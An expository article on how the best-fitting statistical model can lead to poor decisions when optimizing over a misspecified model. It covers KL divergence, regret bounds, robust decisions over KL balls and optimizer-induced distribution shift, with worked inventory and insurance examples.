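# Predictive fit and decision quality when optimizing over a misspecified model

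## Fitting a model and then optimizing over it

Organizations often choose actions using a statistical model they know is only roughly right. A retailer fits a probability distribution to past sales and orders the quantity of stock with the lowest expected cost under that distribution. A fund manager does the same with asset returns, and a finance ministry with the estimated effect of a subsidy. They first fit the model to predict the data as well as possible, then take the action with the best expected result under that model. Statisticians, econometricians and machine-learning researchers have studied this procedure when no version of the model is true, and they have found that the version that predicts best may not lead to the best decisions.

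Fitting averages prediction errors over all the data, but a decision usually depends on one or two features of the distribution, such as how often demand exceeds a certain level. A model can be accurate on average and wrong about those features. Optimization also tends to select actions whose results the model overestimates, and stronger optimization can weaken or even reverse the relationship between predicted and actual results (a Goodhart effect).

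### Log-loss, KL divergence and regret

Write z for the uncertain quantity, P for its true distribution and p for the density of P. The modeller has a class of candidate distributions p_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ. The log-loss of a candidate on an observation z is −log p_θ(z). It is small when the candidate gave z a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average extra log-loss of predicting with the candidate instead of the true distribution, averaged over the true distribution. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Two lines of algebra connect it to maximum likelihood:

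D(P‖p_θ) = E_P[log p(z)] − E_P[log p_θ(z)]

arg min over θ of D(P‖p_θ) = arg max over θ of E_P[log p_θ(z)]

The second line follows because E_P[log p(z)] does not depend on θ. Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average of log p_θ(z) over the observed data, and as the sample grows, that average approaches the expectation in the second line.

Fitting a model and optimizing over it does not require the model class to contain the true distribution P. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) defines a model class as misspecified when P differs from p_θ for every θ. Under suitable conditions, maximum likelihood then converges to the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from P. Statisticians call its parameter "pseudo-true". *The Statistical Compass* (2026) treats this parameter as the target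 of the fitting procedure and warns that this is dangerous when the scientific question was about something else.

Regret measures the quality of a decision, separately from the model's predictive fit. If c(w, z) is the cost of decision w when z occurs, the regret of w is E_P[c(w, z)] minus the lowest expected cost of any available decision, with both expectations under the true distribution P. Fit-then-optimize, also called estimate-then-optimize or predict-then-optimize, estimates θ by maximizing likelihood or minimizing squared error, then chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost under p_θ.

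In a made-up stock-ordering problem, the model with the best predictive fit can lead to a worse decision than one that fits slightly less well. Suppose each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs 9. One more unit of stock loses 1 if demand falls short of it and saves 9 otherwise, so the best order is the level that demand stays below 90% of the time. If true demand is uniform between 0 and 100, the best order is 90, with an expected cost of 45. Suppose the retailer considers only exponential distributions, which are determined by their mean. The one closest to true demand in KL divergence has the correct mean, 50, and a divergence of 0.307 nats. Its 90% point is about 115, so the retailer orders 115 units, more than demand can ever reach, at an expected cost of 65 and a regret of 20. An exponential distribution with mean 39 has a slightly higher divergence, 0.340 nats, and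 underestimates average demand by more than a fifth, but its 90% point is 90, so its regret is zero.

Elmachtoub and colleagues use δ for this kind of gap. It is the expected cost of the decision from the KL-closest model, minus the lowest expected cost of a decision from any model in the class. In the example, δ is about 20. It measures misspecification in units of cost, and it can be zero even when the class describes the distribution badly, provided the errors don't affect the decision.

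Predictive fit and decision quality coincide by construction when the decision is which probability distribution to announce and the loss is log-loss. The regret of announcing p_θ is then exactly D(P‖p_θ). Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018) describe this setting in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* and recount the classical argument for log-loss, which is that no other scoring rule both rewards honest announcements and depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

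For other decisions, log-loss may weight errors differently than the decision-maker would. Jewson and colleagues stress the large weight it puts on the tails of the distribution. A candidate model that gives a one-in-a-million chance to something that happens 1% of the time incurs about 0.08 nats of extra expected log-loss, four times the penalty for giving a fair coin a 40% chance of heads. An insurer would probably also consider the first error worse. But when a decision depends only on typical outcomes, fitting by likelihood may make the model less accurate for those outcomes in order to improve its accuracy in the tails.

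### Bayesian updating leads to the same model

A Bayesian analyst multiplies a prior distribution over θ by the likelihood of the data to get a posterior. Even if the prior spreads belief over the whole class, each observation adds, on average, the difference between two models' KL divergences from the true distribution to the log-odds of the closer model. In the ordering example, more data therefore make the retailer more certain of the model that leads to the worse decision, ordering 115 units instead of 90. The difference in divergence is 0.033 nats, so a thousand sales records are expected to add 33 to that model's log-odds, which corresponds to odds of the order of 10^14 to one in its favour.

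Rigorous versions of this argument go back to Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, which showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a limiting set of parameter values. The set can contain several points, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on a fixed distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the KL-closest points for much larger model classes, and bounded the rate. Their theorems assume independent observations from one fixed distribution, a prior that puts enough weight near the KL-closest model, and a limit on the complexity of the class. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that the usual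 prior-weight condition is not sufficient on its own.

A posterior that concentrates on a wrong model is sometimes harmless. Kleijn and van der Vaart study a regression in which the analyst estimates how the average outcome depends on some inputs and assumes bell-shaped errors around that average. If the real errors have another shape, the posterior still converges to the correct regression function, for the same reason that least squares works without normal errors. A decision that depends only on the average outcome is then safe from that mistake. The retailer's decision depends on the 90% point, and so also on the shape of the errors, which the analyst has assumed rather than learned from the data.

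### Why theory separates inference from decision

The two-step procedure has a respectable origin in Bayesian decision theory. Let L(θ, a) be the loss from action a when the state of the world is θ, and let D stand for the data. The best action minimizes the posterior expected loss,

∫ L(θ, a) p(θ | D) dθ.

The posterior p(θ | D) depends on the prior and the likelihood, neither of which involves the loss L. In *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian* (2011), Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani give this as the reason for the usual practice of computing the posterior without regard to the loss and bringing in the loss afterwards. The true posterior is enough to find the best decision under any loss function. For example, a retailer who mainly wants to avoid running out of stock and one who mainly wants to avoid waste could each find their best order from the same posterior.

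The guarantee depends on two assumptions: the model class contains the truth, and the analyst can compute the posterior exactly. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2022), in *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*, add a third, that the prior expresses what the modeller knew before seeing the data. A poor prior usually does little lasting damage when there are few parameters and plenty of data. The problem is harder for neural networks, because they can have more parameters than observations and nobody can say what a sensible belief about an individual weight would be.

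Without the first assumption, no θ in the class is the true state of the world, so the posterior describes uncertainty about which θ has the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Expected losses computed from it are expectations under models that are all wrong, and Knoblauch and colleagues point out that this problem persists however large the sample grows. The choice of fitting criterion also begins to matter, because methods that minimize different divergences can select different members of the class, and using likelihood means choosing one of those answers. If the class contained the truth, these methods would agree in the limit, since every divergence reaches its minimum of zero there.

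If the model class is right but the computation is approximate, the analyst uses a simpler distribution in place of the posterior. This distribution may be close to the posterior overall but inaccurate in the region that matters for the decision. Either a wrong model class or an approximate computation is enough to break the guarantee. Both are common in large-scale machine learning, and fixing one does not fix the other.

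### When the KL-closest parameter is still the right one

Econometricians have argued about this for decades, because they often want to know something that prediction alone cannot tell them, such as the effect of an untried policy. In *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025) distinguish two kinds of misspecification. A model is statistically misspecified if it cannot match the distribution of the data. It is econometrically misspecified if it gets the relation between the data and the quantity of interest wrong, which can happen even when the fit is perfect.

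In one of their examples, a treatment's effect differs between people and, unknown to the analyst, only people on one side of the median response ever receive it. A regression then recovers the average effect among that half. The data look exactly as they would under random assignment in a population with those effects, so no test of fit can reveal the problem, and a policy that extends the treatment to everyone would be based on the wrong average effect.

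Better error bars do not help if the model estimates the wrong quantity. Since the 1980s many applied researchers have used "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid when the model is wrong. These measure uncertainty about the pseudo-true parameter. *The Statistical Compass* points out that they do not show whether that parameter is the treatment effect or prediction the analyst wanted.

*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) examines when a decision-maker may act on the pseudo-true value, in a simplified problem where the analyst knows the distribution of the data exactly and so faces no sampling error. The model implies k linear equations in m unknowns, Y − Xθ = 0, where the analyst can compute Y and X from the data. At the true θ, the equations miss by some amount η. The pseudo-true value is the θ that minimizes the weighted size of the miss, and J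 is the square of that minimum. The minimum is a lower bound on the size of the misspecification, and the data give no upper bound. Treating the pseudo-true value as the truth therefore means assuming that the misspecification is as small as the data allow.

Andrews and colleagues then find that a Bayesian would accept that assumption under a prior in which misses of equal weighted size are equally likely in every direction, the expected misspecification is close to zero, and the distribution of misses has thin tails, as a normal distribution does. As the expected misspecification shrinks to zero, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value, and for bounded, well-behaved losses the best action converges to the fit-then-optimize action.

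The result is fragile because the concentration fails when J is above zero and the decision-maker puts even a tiny weight on a prior that allows for misspecification of any size. Replacing the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed Student t has the same effect. J above zero means that the data have already contradicted the model, so the justification is weakest in the cases where a careful analyst would want it.

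Some decisions don't depend on how large the misspecification is expected to be. In one of the paper's examples, a government sets a subsidy whose ideal level equals the average treatment effect, and the loss is the squared error. With a normal prior on the misspecification and a flat prior on the effect, the best subsidy equals the pseudo-true value however large the expected misspecification is. The uncertainty around that value remains, but it doesn't affect the best subsidy because squared loss is symmetric. It would affect the choice if overshooting were penalized more than undershooting.

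When the uncertainty matters, Andrews and colleagues propose an interval centred on the pseudo-true value, with a half-width proportional to √(J/(k − m)). The interval widens as the model fits worse, and it covers the true parameter with the stated average probability under every prior in the class they study. The theorems concern linear minimum-distance estimation, a relative of maximum likelihood, so they do not automatically apply to maximum likelihood itself. But maximum likelihood also raises the question of what reason there is to think that the true parameter is at the best-fitting point.

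Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calls the two-step procedure "as-if optimization" because it picks the action that would be optimal if the estimate were accurate. He proposes judging it, like any other decision rule, by its performance across all states of the world that the decision-maker considers feasible, including those outside the model. The retailer could apply that test by simulating uniform demand, demand with two peaks and demand with occasional surges, fitting an exponential distribution to each, and recording the regret of the resulting orders.

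### Three uses of KL divergence

KL divergence appears in three roles in this literature, and a small value in one of them guarantees nothing about the other two.

- **Model against data:** D(P‖p_θ) measures how much worse a model predicts than the true distribution would.
- **Approximation against posterior:** D(q‖p(θ | D)), which standard variational inference minimizes, measures how far a tractable stand-in q lies from the exact posterior, and it can be zero when every model in the class is poor.
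- **Optimized policy against starting policy:** D(π‖π₀) measures how far training has moved a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, away from the policy π₀ that it started from, and the true distribution of outcomes does not enter into it.

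## Checking whether a good fit implies a good decision

A small KL divergence between the true distribution and a fitted model limits the regret of acting on the model. But the limit depends on how widely payoffs can vary, and it doesn't separate errors that affect the decision from errors that don't. This is a problem even when future outcomes follow the same distribution as the data and the data cover every outcome that matters.

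### A bound on regret

The bound uses the total variation distance, TV, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. E_P(w) is the expected cost of decision w under the true distribution P, and E_Q(w) is its expected cost under the fitted model Q. If the cost of w varies by at most B across outcomes, E_P(w) and E_Q(w) differ by at most B·TV. This is because changing Q into P moves a share TV of the probability between outcomes, and each unit moved changes the expected cost by at most B.

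Let w_Q be the best decision under the model and w_P the best decision under the true distribution. Then

E_P(w_Q) ≤ E_Q(w_Q) + B·TV ≤ E_Q(w_P) + B·TV ≤ E_P(w_P) + 2B·TV.

The middle step holds because no decision is cheaper than w_Q under the model. The regret of w_Q is therefore at most 2B·TV. Jewson and colleagues give this result for utilities bounded by 1, and argue that decision-makers should want closeness in total variation above all. Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), turns it into a bound in terms of the KL divergence D(P‖Q):

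regret ≤ B·√(2·KL).

Because of the square root, the bound is useful only when the divergence is very small. To guarantee regret below 1% of B, the divergence has to be below 0.00005 nats. At 0.5 nats the bound equals B, which gives no new information because regret can never exceed B.

The bound also doesn't help when B is very large. If costs grow without limit, as they do when each unit of unmet demand adds to the cost, B is infinite and so is the bound. A misspecified class may also contain no model with a small divergence, however much data the analyst collects. Jewson and colleagues consider a large divergence almost inevitable in high-dimensional problems. One reason is that divergences add up across independent quantities. If a model of the demand for 50 independent products has a divergence of 0.01 nats for each product, its total divergence is 0.5 nats. If the retailer can order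 each product separately, it is better to apply the bound to each one, which gives 14% of that product's B.

The KL divergence also can't be observed directly, because fresh data give an estimate of the model's average log-loss but not of the true distribution's. If a more flexible model predicts fresh data better by 0.1 nats per observation, the first model's divergence is at least 0.1 nats, apart from sampling error. The regret bound, however, requires an upper limit on the divergence.

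A similar bound exists for models that predict a single value instead of a distribution. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) considers problems such as finding the cheapest route, where total cost is a sum of uncertain prices. Regret is at most the size of the prediction error times the diameter of the set of possible decisions. A perfect prediction therefore gives zero regret, but so does a badly wrong one that leads to the same route.

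### A rare event with a large cost

Suppose the owner of a building would lose 10,000 in a fire. The true probability of a fire this year is 0.001, but the owner's model puts it at 0.000001. Insurance costs 1. The expected loss under the model is 0.01, so the owner declines the insurance. The true expected loss is 10, so declining has a regret of 9.

The KL divergence is

0.001·ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999·ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0059 nats.

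The model's probability of a fire is too low by a factor of 1,000, but fires are so rare that the error adds little to the average log-loss. The divergence is the same as that of a model that gives a fair coin a 44.6% chance of heads.

The total variation distance is about 0.001, so the bound 2B·TV is 20, which is reasonably close to the actual regret. The bound from Pinsker's inequality is 1,087, more than a hundred times the true expected loss. The owner can get a much tighter bound than Pinsker's by using the price of insurance. At a price of 1, insurance is worth buying if the probability of a fire is above 0.0001. If a model puts that probability at or below 0.0001, a divergence of 0.0059 nats means the true probability is at most 0.0026, so the regret is at most 25.

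Testing the model on fresh data may not reveal the error. A set of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no fires, in which case the wrong model gets a slightly better log-loss than the true probabilities. Comparing the costs of the decisions has the same weakness, because declining insurance looks cheaper in records without a fire. With 5,000 records, the chance of no fires falls below 1%. The reliability of this test depends more on the number of costly events in the data than on the total number of records.

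If the model gave fire a probability of exactly zero, the KL divergence would be infinite, while the total variation distance would still be about 0.001. Jewson and colleagues treat such gaps as a reason to fit models differently, since Bayesian updating gives almost no weight to a model like this even if it would lead to nearly optimal decisions. They suggest the Hellinger distance H as one alternative because it bounds total variation from both sides (H² ≤ TV ≤ √2·H) and is easier to compute. However, it requires estimating the data's density, and it can use small samples less efficiently when the model class contains the true distribution.

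This alternative would probably not help the building's owner, because the total variation distance is already tiny and the decision is still wrong. Jewson and colleagues have in mind decisions with bounded stakes, such as choosing a treatment that works for most patients.

### Ordering stock with a normal model

Even when the divergence is large, the size of the loss still depends on the decision. Suppose demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the retailer considers only normal distributions. The closest normal distribution in KL divergence has mean 1 and variance 1, with a divergence of about 0.42 nats. It assigns a 16% probability to negative demand.

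Suppose each unit of unmet demand costs 99 and each unsold unit costs 1. The best order is then the 99th percentile of demand, which is 3.33 under the normal model and 4.61 under the true distribution. The true expected cost of ordering w units is w − 1 + 100·e^(−w), so the retailer's order of 3.33 costs 5.92 on average, 28% more than the best order's average cost of 4.61.

The model would also underestimate the cost of the order it recommends, predicting 2.67. Nearly all of the difference comes from shortages. The model predicts an average shortage cost of 0.34, but the true figure is 3.56.

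If unmet demand and unsold stock both cost 1 per unit, the best order is the median of demand. The normal model puts the median at 1, and ordering that amount has an expected cost of 0.736. Ordering the true median, 0.69, has an expected cost of 0.693. The same fitted model, with the same divergence of 0.42 nats, now raises the cost by only about 6%. As far as the order is concerned, the exponential and normal distributions differ less around the middle than in the upper tail.

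The retailer can detect the costly error without knowing the true distribution by counting how often demand exceeds 3.33. The model predicts that this will happen in about 10 of every 1,000 periods, but under the true distribution it happens in about 36. A normal distribution with a larger variance would give the right order, and the retailer could find one by choosing the parameters to minimize cost instead of maximizing likelihood.

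### How log-loss weighs different decisions

For events that either happen or don't, we can work out exactly how log-loss weighs errors. Suppose a decision-maker acts whenever the forecast probability is at least some threshold c. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) equates c with the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. For the building's owner, buying insurance when there is no fire wastes 1, and a fire without insurance costs 9,999 more than a fire with it. The threshold is therefore 1/10,000.

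To compare decisions with different thresholds, *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) scales the costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Let p be the true probability and q the forecast. Acting has an expected cost of c(1 − p), and not acting has an expected cost of (1 − c)p. The difference is c − p. If c lies between p and q, the forecast leads to the wrong choice and the regret is |p − c|. Otherwise the regret is zero. Adding up the regret over all thresholds, with weight 1/(c(1 − c)), gives the KL divergence:

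D(p‖q) = ∫₀¹ regret(c) · dc / (c(1 − c)).

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) states the same identity in bits and attributes the general form to Schervish (1989). A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Schervish showed that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule for yes/no events is a weighted total of these threshold losses. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* follows the treatment by Buja and co-authors (2005) and traces the idea to Shuford and colleagues (1966).

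Log-loss weights a range of thresholds by the difference in log-odds between its ends. The range from 0.0001 to 0.001 gets a weight of 2.3, nearly three times that of the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and the weights grow without limit near 0 and 1. But log-loss also counts many decisions that the owner will never face. The divergence of 0.0059 nats is the weighted total of the regret at every threshold between 0.000001 and 0.001. The owner has only one threshold, 0.0001, where the regret is 0.0009 on the scaled costs, or 9 in the original units.

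A second model puts the probability of fire at 0.009, nine times the true value. Its divergence is 0.0058 nats, almost the same as that of the first model. At a price of 1, an owner using the second model correctly buys the insurance. At a price of 50, the owner still buys it, although it is worth only 10, for a regret of 40, while the first model leads to the right decision. Log-loss can't show which model is better for the owner, because that depends on the price.

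Another score may weigh the thresholds differently without being any more suitable. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, gives all thresholds equal weight. It ranks the first model well ahead of the second, although the first leads to the wrong decision at a price of 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) observes that such disagreements between proper scores are not uncommon in practice, and that there is no obvious general reason to prefer one score. The area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, does not score individual forecasts but has a similar problem. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) recounts Hand's finding that, for a calibrated classifier, this measure amounts to averaging over a particular, undesirable distribution of cost ratios.

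If the decision-maker knows roughly which range of thresholds matters, a better check is to score the model over only that range. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) does this by replacing any forecast outside the range with the nearest endpoint before computing the score. Suppose the owner expects insurance prices between 1 and 5, which correspond to thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.0005. The first model's excess log-loss is then 0.0012 nats. The second model's is zero, and it leads to the right decision at all of these prices. The restricted score remains proper, but it no longer distinguishes between forecasts beyond the same endpoint, so it should not guide decisions at other prices.

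The weights can also vary smoothly. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers AI agents that report their probability of completing a task. One of its scores gives more weight to low thresholds, to penalize high reported probabilities in runs that later fail. Such errors can delay handing the task to a person.

When a model makes different predictions for different cases, its errors matter most where the best decision changes. Liu gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarized by a number x. A least-squares line fitted to the cost data puts the point for switching routes at x = 4, when the right point is about 1. An alternative line fits the data much worse but gets the switching point right. Large differences between distributions can also be harmless. In the same example,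 adding 5 to the uncertain cost wherever x is below 1 creates a large KL divergence but changes none of the best decisions.

Liu also describes checking an individual decision by measuring how far the predicted costs would have to move before another decision became optimal. If that distance is greater than the radius of the confidence region around the prediction, no value in the region would change the decision. With a misspecified model, the region must also allow for model error, but ordinary confidence regions usually allow only for sampling error.

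### Finding the worst case near the fitted model

The previous checks require either data on the high-loss outcomes or knowledge of where the decision changes. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) describes a more general check, which builds on earlier work in economics by Hansen and Sargent. It finds an action's highest expected loss under any distribution within a KL divergence C of the fitted model (a KL ball of radius C).

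The worst distribution has a simple form. If the fitted model has density q(z) and action a has loss L(a, z), the worst density is proportional to

q(z)·exp(λ·L(a, z)),

where λ is zero when C is zero and increases with C. Outcomes that are more costly for action a become more probable. To compute the worst case, the analyst draws outcomes from the fitted model, gives each one a weight proportional to exp(λ·L(a, z)), and takes the weighted average loss. Repeating this for each action and for larger values of λ shows how large C must be before another action has the lower worst-case loss. As λ increases from zero, the expected loss at first rises at a rate equal to the variance of the loss. An action that is only slightly better on average but has much more variable losses can therefore lose its lead quickly.

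In the fire example, buying insurance costs 1 under every distribution. Declining has a worst-case expected loss above 1 once the ball includes a fire probability above 0.0001. This happens at a radius of 0.00036 nats, which is the divergence from a fair coin to one with a 48.7% chance of heads. The owner can see that the decision to decline depends on an extremely accurate model without knowing the true probability.

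However, simulation could easily miss this. The fitted model gives fire a probability of one in a million, so 10,000 simulated years have a 99% chance of containing no fires. Changing the weights on those years can't add a fire, so the worst-case loss from declining would appear to be zero. For rare events, the analyst should calculate the worst case exactly or simulate more of the costly outcomes.

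In the stock-ordering example, a ball with a radius of 0.42 nats is just large enough to include the true distribution. The shortage cost is again 99 and the cost of unsold stock is 1.

| Order | Expected cost under the normal model | True expected cost | Worst expected cost in the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.33, best under the normal model | 2.67 | 5.92 | 16.8 |
| 4.61, best under the true distribution | 3.61 | 4.61 | 10.9 |
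| 6.3, best in the worst case | 5.30 | 5.48 | 9.7 |

Choosing the order with the best worst case lowers the true expected cost, but only from 5.92 to 5.48. The retailer now orders too much, because the ball contains distributions that put more probability on high demand than the true one does. The retailer knows the exact divergence, but to find the best order it would also need to know how the true distribution differs from the model.

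Watson and Holmes apply the method to a published model of breast cancer screening. They compare 32 schedules with different starting ages and intervals, using a loss that penalises each screen and any tumour not found before symptoms appear. Under the fitted model, starting at 59 and screening every 15 months has the lowest expected loss. About 10% of outcomes drive the expected loss, and a small increase in C is enough to make a start at 55 better in the worst case. But the schedules have similar expected losses, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. Watson and Holmes distinguish decision robustness, where the best action stays the same under small changes to the model, from loss robustness, where the expected loss of the action stays about the same. The screening problem has only loss robustness, which is arguably more important for somebody worried about regret.

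A worst-case analysis can also be too pessimistic. In an invented example about funding a vaccine, keeping the existing policy has a slightly lower expected loss than vaccination, but its loss is much more variable. In the worst case, it stops being the better option at a very small radius. Watson and Holmes then reweight the simulated outcomes at random, without favouring the high-loss ones, and count how often each policy is better. The preference for the existing policy is stable under this reweighting. The two results are compatible because only a particular kind of model error would reverse the decision. Whether such an error is plausible depends on what the analyst knows about the disease and the vaccine.

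### Choosing the radius

To choose an action using a KL ball, the analyst has to decide how far the true distribution could be from the model. Fresh data alone give only a lower limit on that distance. Watson and Holmes call the choice of radius an open problem.

Hansen and Sargent set the radius of the ball by asking which distributions could not be reliably distinguished from the model using the available data. The analyst chooses an acceptable probability of error for a statistical test between the model and an alternative, then finds the corresponding radius by simulation. This makes sense when the modeller has already corrected every error detectable in the data, but it works badly when the data have already contradicted the model class. In the stock-ordering example, each sale adds an average of 0.42 nats of evidence against the normal model. With several hundred sales, the radius would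 be far below 0.42, and the ball would exclude the true distribution. The retailer should then change the model instead of relying on the ball.

Watson and Holmes suggest looking at the weights on the simulated outcomes, and propose as an upper limit the radius at which 1% of the outcomes have 99% of the weight. This is about 4.5 nats, so it leaves a very wide range of possible radii. They also mention McCulloch's 1989 proposal to express a divergence as the difference between a fair coin and a biased one, but doubt that it carries over well to continuous distributions. The fire example shows that the coin comparison can also be falsely reassuring for a yes/no event, since the difference between a 50% and a 44.6% chance of heads seems harmless.

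The distribution at the ball's centre also matters. Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, point out that a ball around the posterior for a parameter can give a false impression of robustness. As data accumulate, the posterior becomes very narrow, and a ball of fixed radius around it allows only tiny changes in the parameter. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 sales records and is uncertain only about the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. Shifting the posterior's centre by d gives a divergence of 10,000·d²/2 nats, so a radius of 0.42 nats allows a shift of only 0.009. The ball also never includes a demand distribution that isn't based on the normal model. A ball around the predicted demand distribution avoids this problem because it contains distributions of other shapes.

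Robert and Rousseau doubt that any general rule for the radius will work, partly because people have little intuition for KL divergences. They suggest limiting a quantity that the decision-maker understands. For example, the retailer might judge from experience with similar products that demand exceeds 5 units in at most 2% of periods, and then consider only distributions that satisfy this limit. Setting the limit still requires judgement, but someone who knows the business can make and defend that judgement.

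### When the best decision does not depend on the radius

For some decisions the analyst can avoid choosing a radius. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, uses the example of an official who must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial held only in Pennsylvania. The model may be econometrically misspecified no matter how well it fits the Pennsylvania data, and the official cannot settle on a prior for the national effect.

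Adusumilli's framework pairs the likelihood with every possible prior, then adds every joint distribution of the parameter and the data within a KL divergence K of one of these pairs. The best decision rule has the lowest worst-case expected loss over this larger set. Allowing for a wrong likelihood replaces each loss ℓ with exp(ℓ/λ), where λ decreases as K increases. Large losses therefore count for more. The framework handles uncertainty about the prior separately, by finding the least favourable prior.

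In two types of problem, the official's best rule in large samples is to use the maximum likelihood estimate as if the model were correct, whatever the value of K. The first is estimating a quantity when overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally bad. The second is deciding whether to approve a treatment when the loss is the benefit given up by making the wrong choice. Adusumilli explains this by symmetry. The framework allows for errors in every direction around the reference likelihood, and the losses are symmetric too, so moving away from the efficient estimate makes the worst case worse. The subsidy result of Andrews and colleagues also relied on a symmetric loss.

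The main proofs assume bounded losses and priors concentrated near a reference value, though Adusumilli extends the results to wider priors. They show which available rule is best, but not that its regret is small. The worst-case loss still increases with K, and the official doesn't know how different Pennsylvania is from the rest of the country. The results also don't apply to the retailer, for whom a shortage is 99 times as costly as a surplus of the same size. Allowing for 0.42 nats of misspecification raises the order that minimizes the retailer's worst-case loss from 3.33 to 6.3, so the choice of radius strongly affects the decision.

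## Checking whether the optimizer will leave the data

The checks so far assume that the model will be used on cases like those used to fit and test it. Optimization can break that assumption. A retailer that has charged between 8 and 10 for years may find that its demand model predicts the highest profit at a price of 3. The model's accuracy at the usual prices is then little help in deciding whether to charge 3.

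### How much the error can grow

Let x be a case, such as a price, a molecule or a loan applicant, and let e(x) be the size of the model's error on it. Write p_data(x) for the frequency of x in the data on which the analyst measured accuracy, and p_opt(x) for its frequency among the optimizer's choices. The density ratio is r(x) = p_opt(x)/p_data(x), and

E_opt[e(x)] = E_data[r(x)·e(x)] ≤ (largest r) · E_data[e(x)].

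If the optimizer chooses no case more than three times as often as it occurs in the data, the average error at most triples. If it chooses cases that never occur in the data, the ratio of the two frequencies is infinite, and the measured accuracy puts no limit on the average error.

Suppose 0.1% of a retailer's sales records come from deep discounts. The demand model is exact at every other price, but at deep discounts its KL divergence from true demand is 1 nat. The average divergence over the records is then only 0.001 nats. If the retailer uses this model to order stock, the earlier bound, regret ≤ B·√(2·KL), limits its average regret across the recorded prices to 0.045B. If the retailer moves every product to a deep discount because the model predicts high profits there, the density ratio is 1,000 and the average divergence is 1 nat. The bound becomes 1.41B, which exceeds the largest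 possible regret.

The error grows by the full factor only if the optimizer's choices fall where the errors are. Unfortunately, optimization favours such cases, because a case that the model overestimates gets a higher score than it deserves. Let f(x) be the true value of a case and h(x) its predicted value. If x̂ has the highest predicted value and x* the highest true value, then

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ [f(x*) − h(x*)] + [h(x̂) − f(x̂)],

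because h(x*) is at most h(x̂). The first bracket is the amount by which the model underestimates the best case, and the second is the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one. Testing the chosen case can reveal the overestimate, but it can't show that the model has overlooked something better.

### Problems that are easy to learn and easy to optimize

A model with good average accuracy can be useless for optimization, even when the objective is easy to learn from samples and would be easy to optimize approximately if it were fully known. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several proofs of this by Balkanski and co-authors. One concerns maximum coverage, the problem of picking a limited number of sets that together contain as many elements as possible. With full access to the problem, a simple greedy algorithm achieves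 at least 63% of the best possible value. An analyst with a moderate number of random samples can also learn to predict the value of almost any selection. Yet no algorithm that uses only those samples can guarantee a constant fraction of the best value, whatever distribution the samples come from.

A similar result holds for a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, which standard methods minimize efficiently. No algorithm can guarantee a solution whose value is much less than 1/2 above the minimum if the number of samples grows only polynomially with the number of dimensions. The best solution here depends on a hidden grouping of the dimensions. The samples reveal enough of the grouping to predict nearly every value, but they almost never reveal the part that determines the optimum.

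Qian and colleagues then prove that accuracy along the optimizer's path is enough in some settings. Greedy and local search on certain problems with diminishing returns need accurate learned values only at the points the algorithm evaluates, and gradient descent on convex functions needs accurate learned gradients only along its path. This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy everywhere, but hard to verify in advance because the path depends on the fitted model.

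### Searching a fitted predictor for better designs

Engineers and biologists face this problem when they want a better protein, molecule or material but have only a fixed set of past measurements. They fit a predictor to the measurements and search for designs it rates highly. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) provides eight test problems of this kind. In one, the method must find a DNA sequence of length 8 that binds strongly to a particular protein, given only the worse half of all possible sequences. Others involve drug-like molecules, superconductors, robot bodies and neural networks. Each method proposes 128 designs, and its score is the true value of the best one, averaged over eight runs. For the molecules and superconductors, the "true" value comes from another fitted model with access to more data.

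The simplest method fits a neural network, then takes 200 gradient steps to increase the predicted value, starting from the 128 best designs in the data. On four of the eight problems, the best resulting design was worse than the best design in the data, although two of the differences were tiny. On the problem of designing an ant-like robot, the score fell from 0.565 to 0.293 even though the predicted performance rose.

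On the other four problems, the same method found designs that scored higher than the best one in the data. In one DNA task, the scores were 0.977 and 0.439. Trabucco and colleagues explain that if a design's value is a sum of contributions from separate parts, the data may contain the best version of each part without containing the best combination. The density ratio for that combination is infinite, but a model that learns the separate contributions can still predict its value. Coverage is therefore not strictly necessary if the model has the right structure. But the analyst is then relying on that structure being right, and checking the model's fit to the existing data may not test this.

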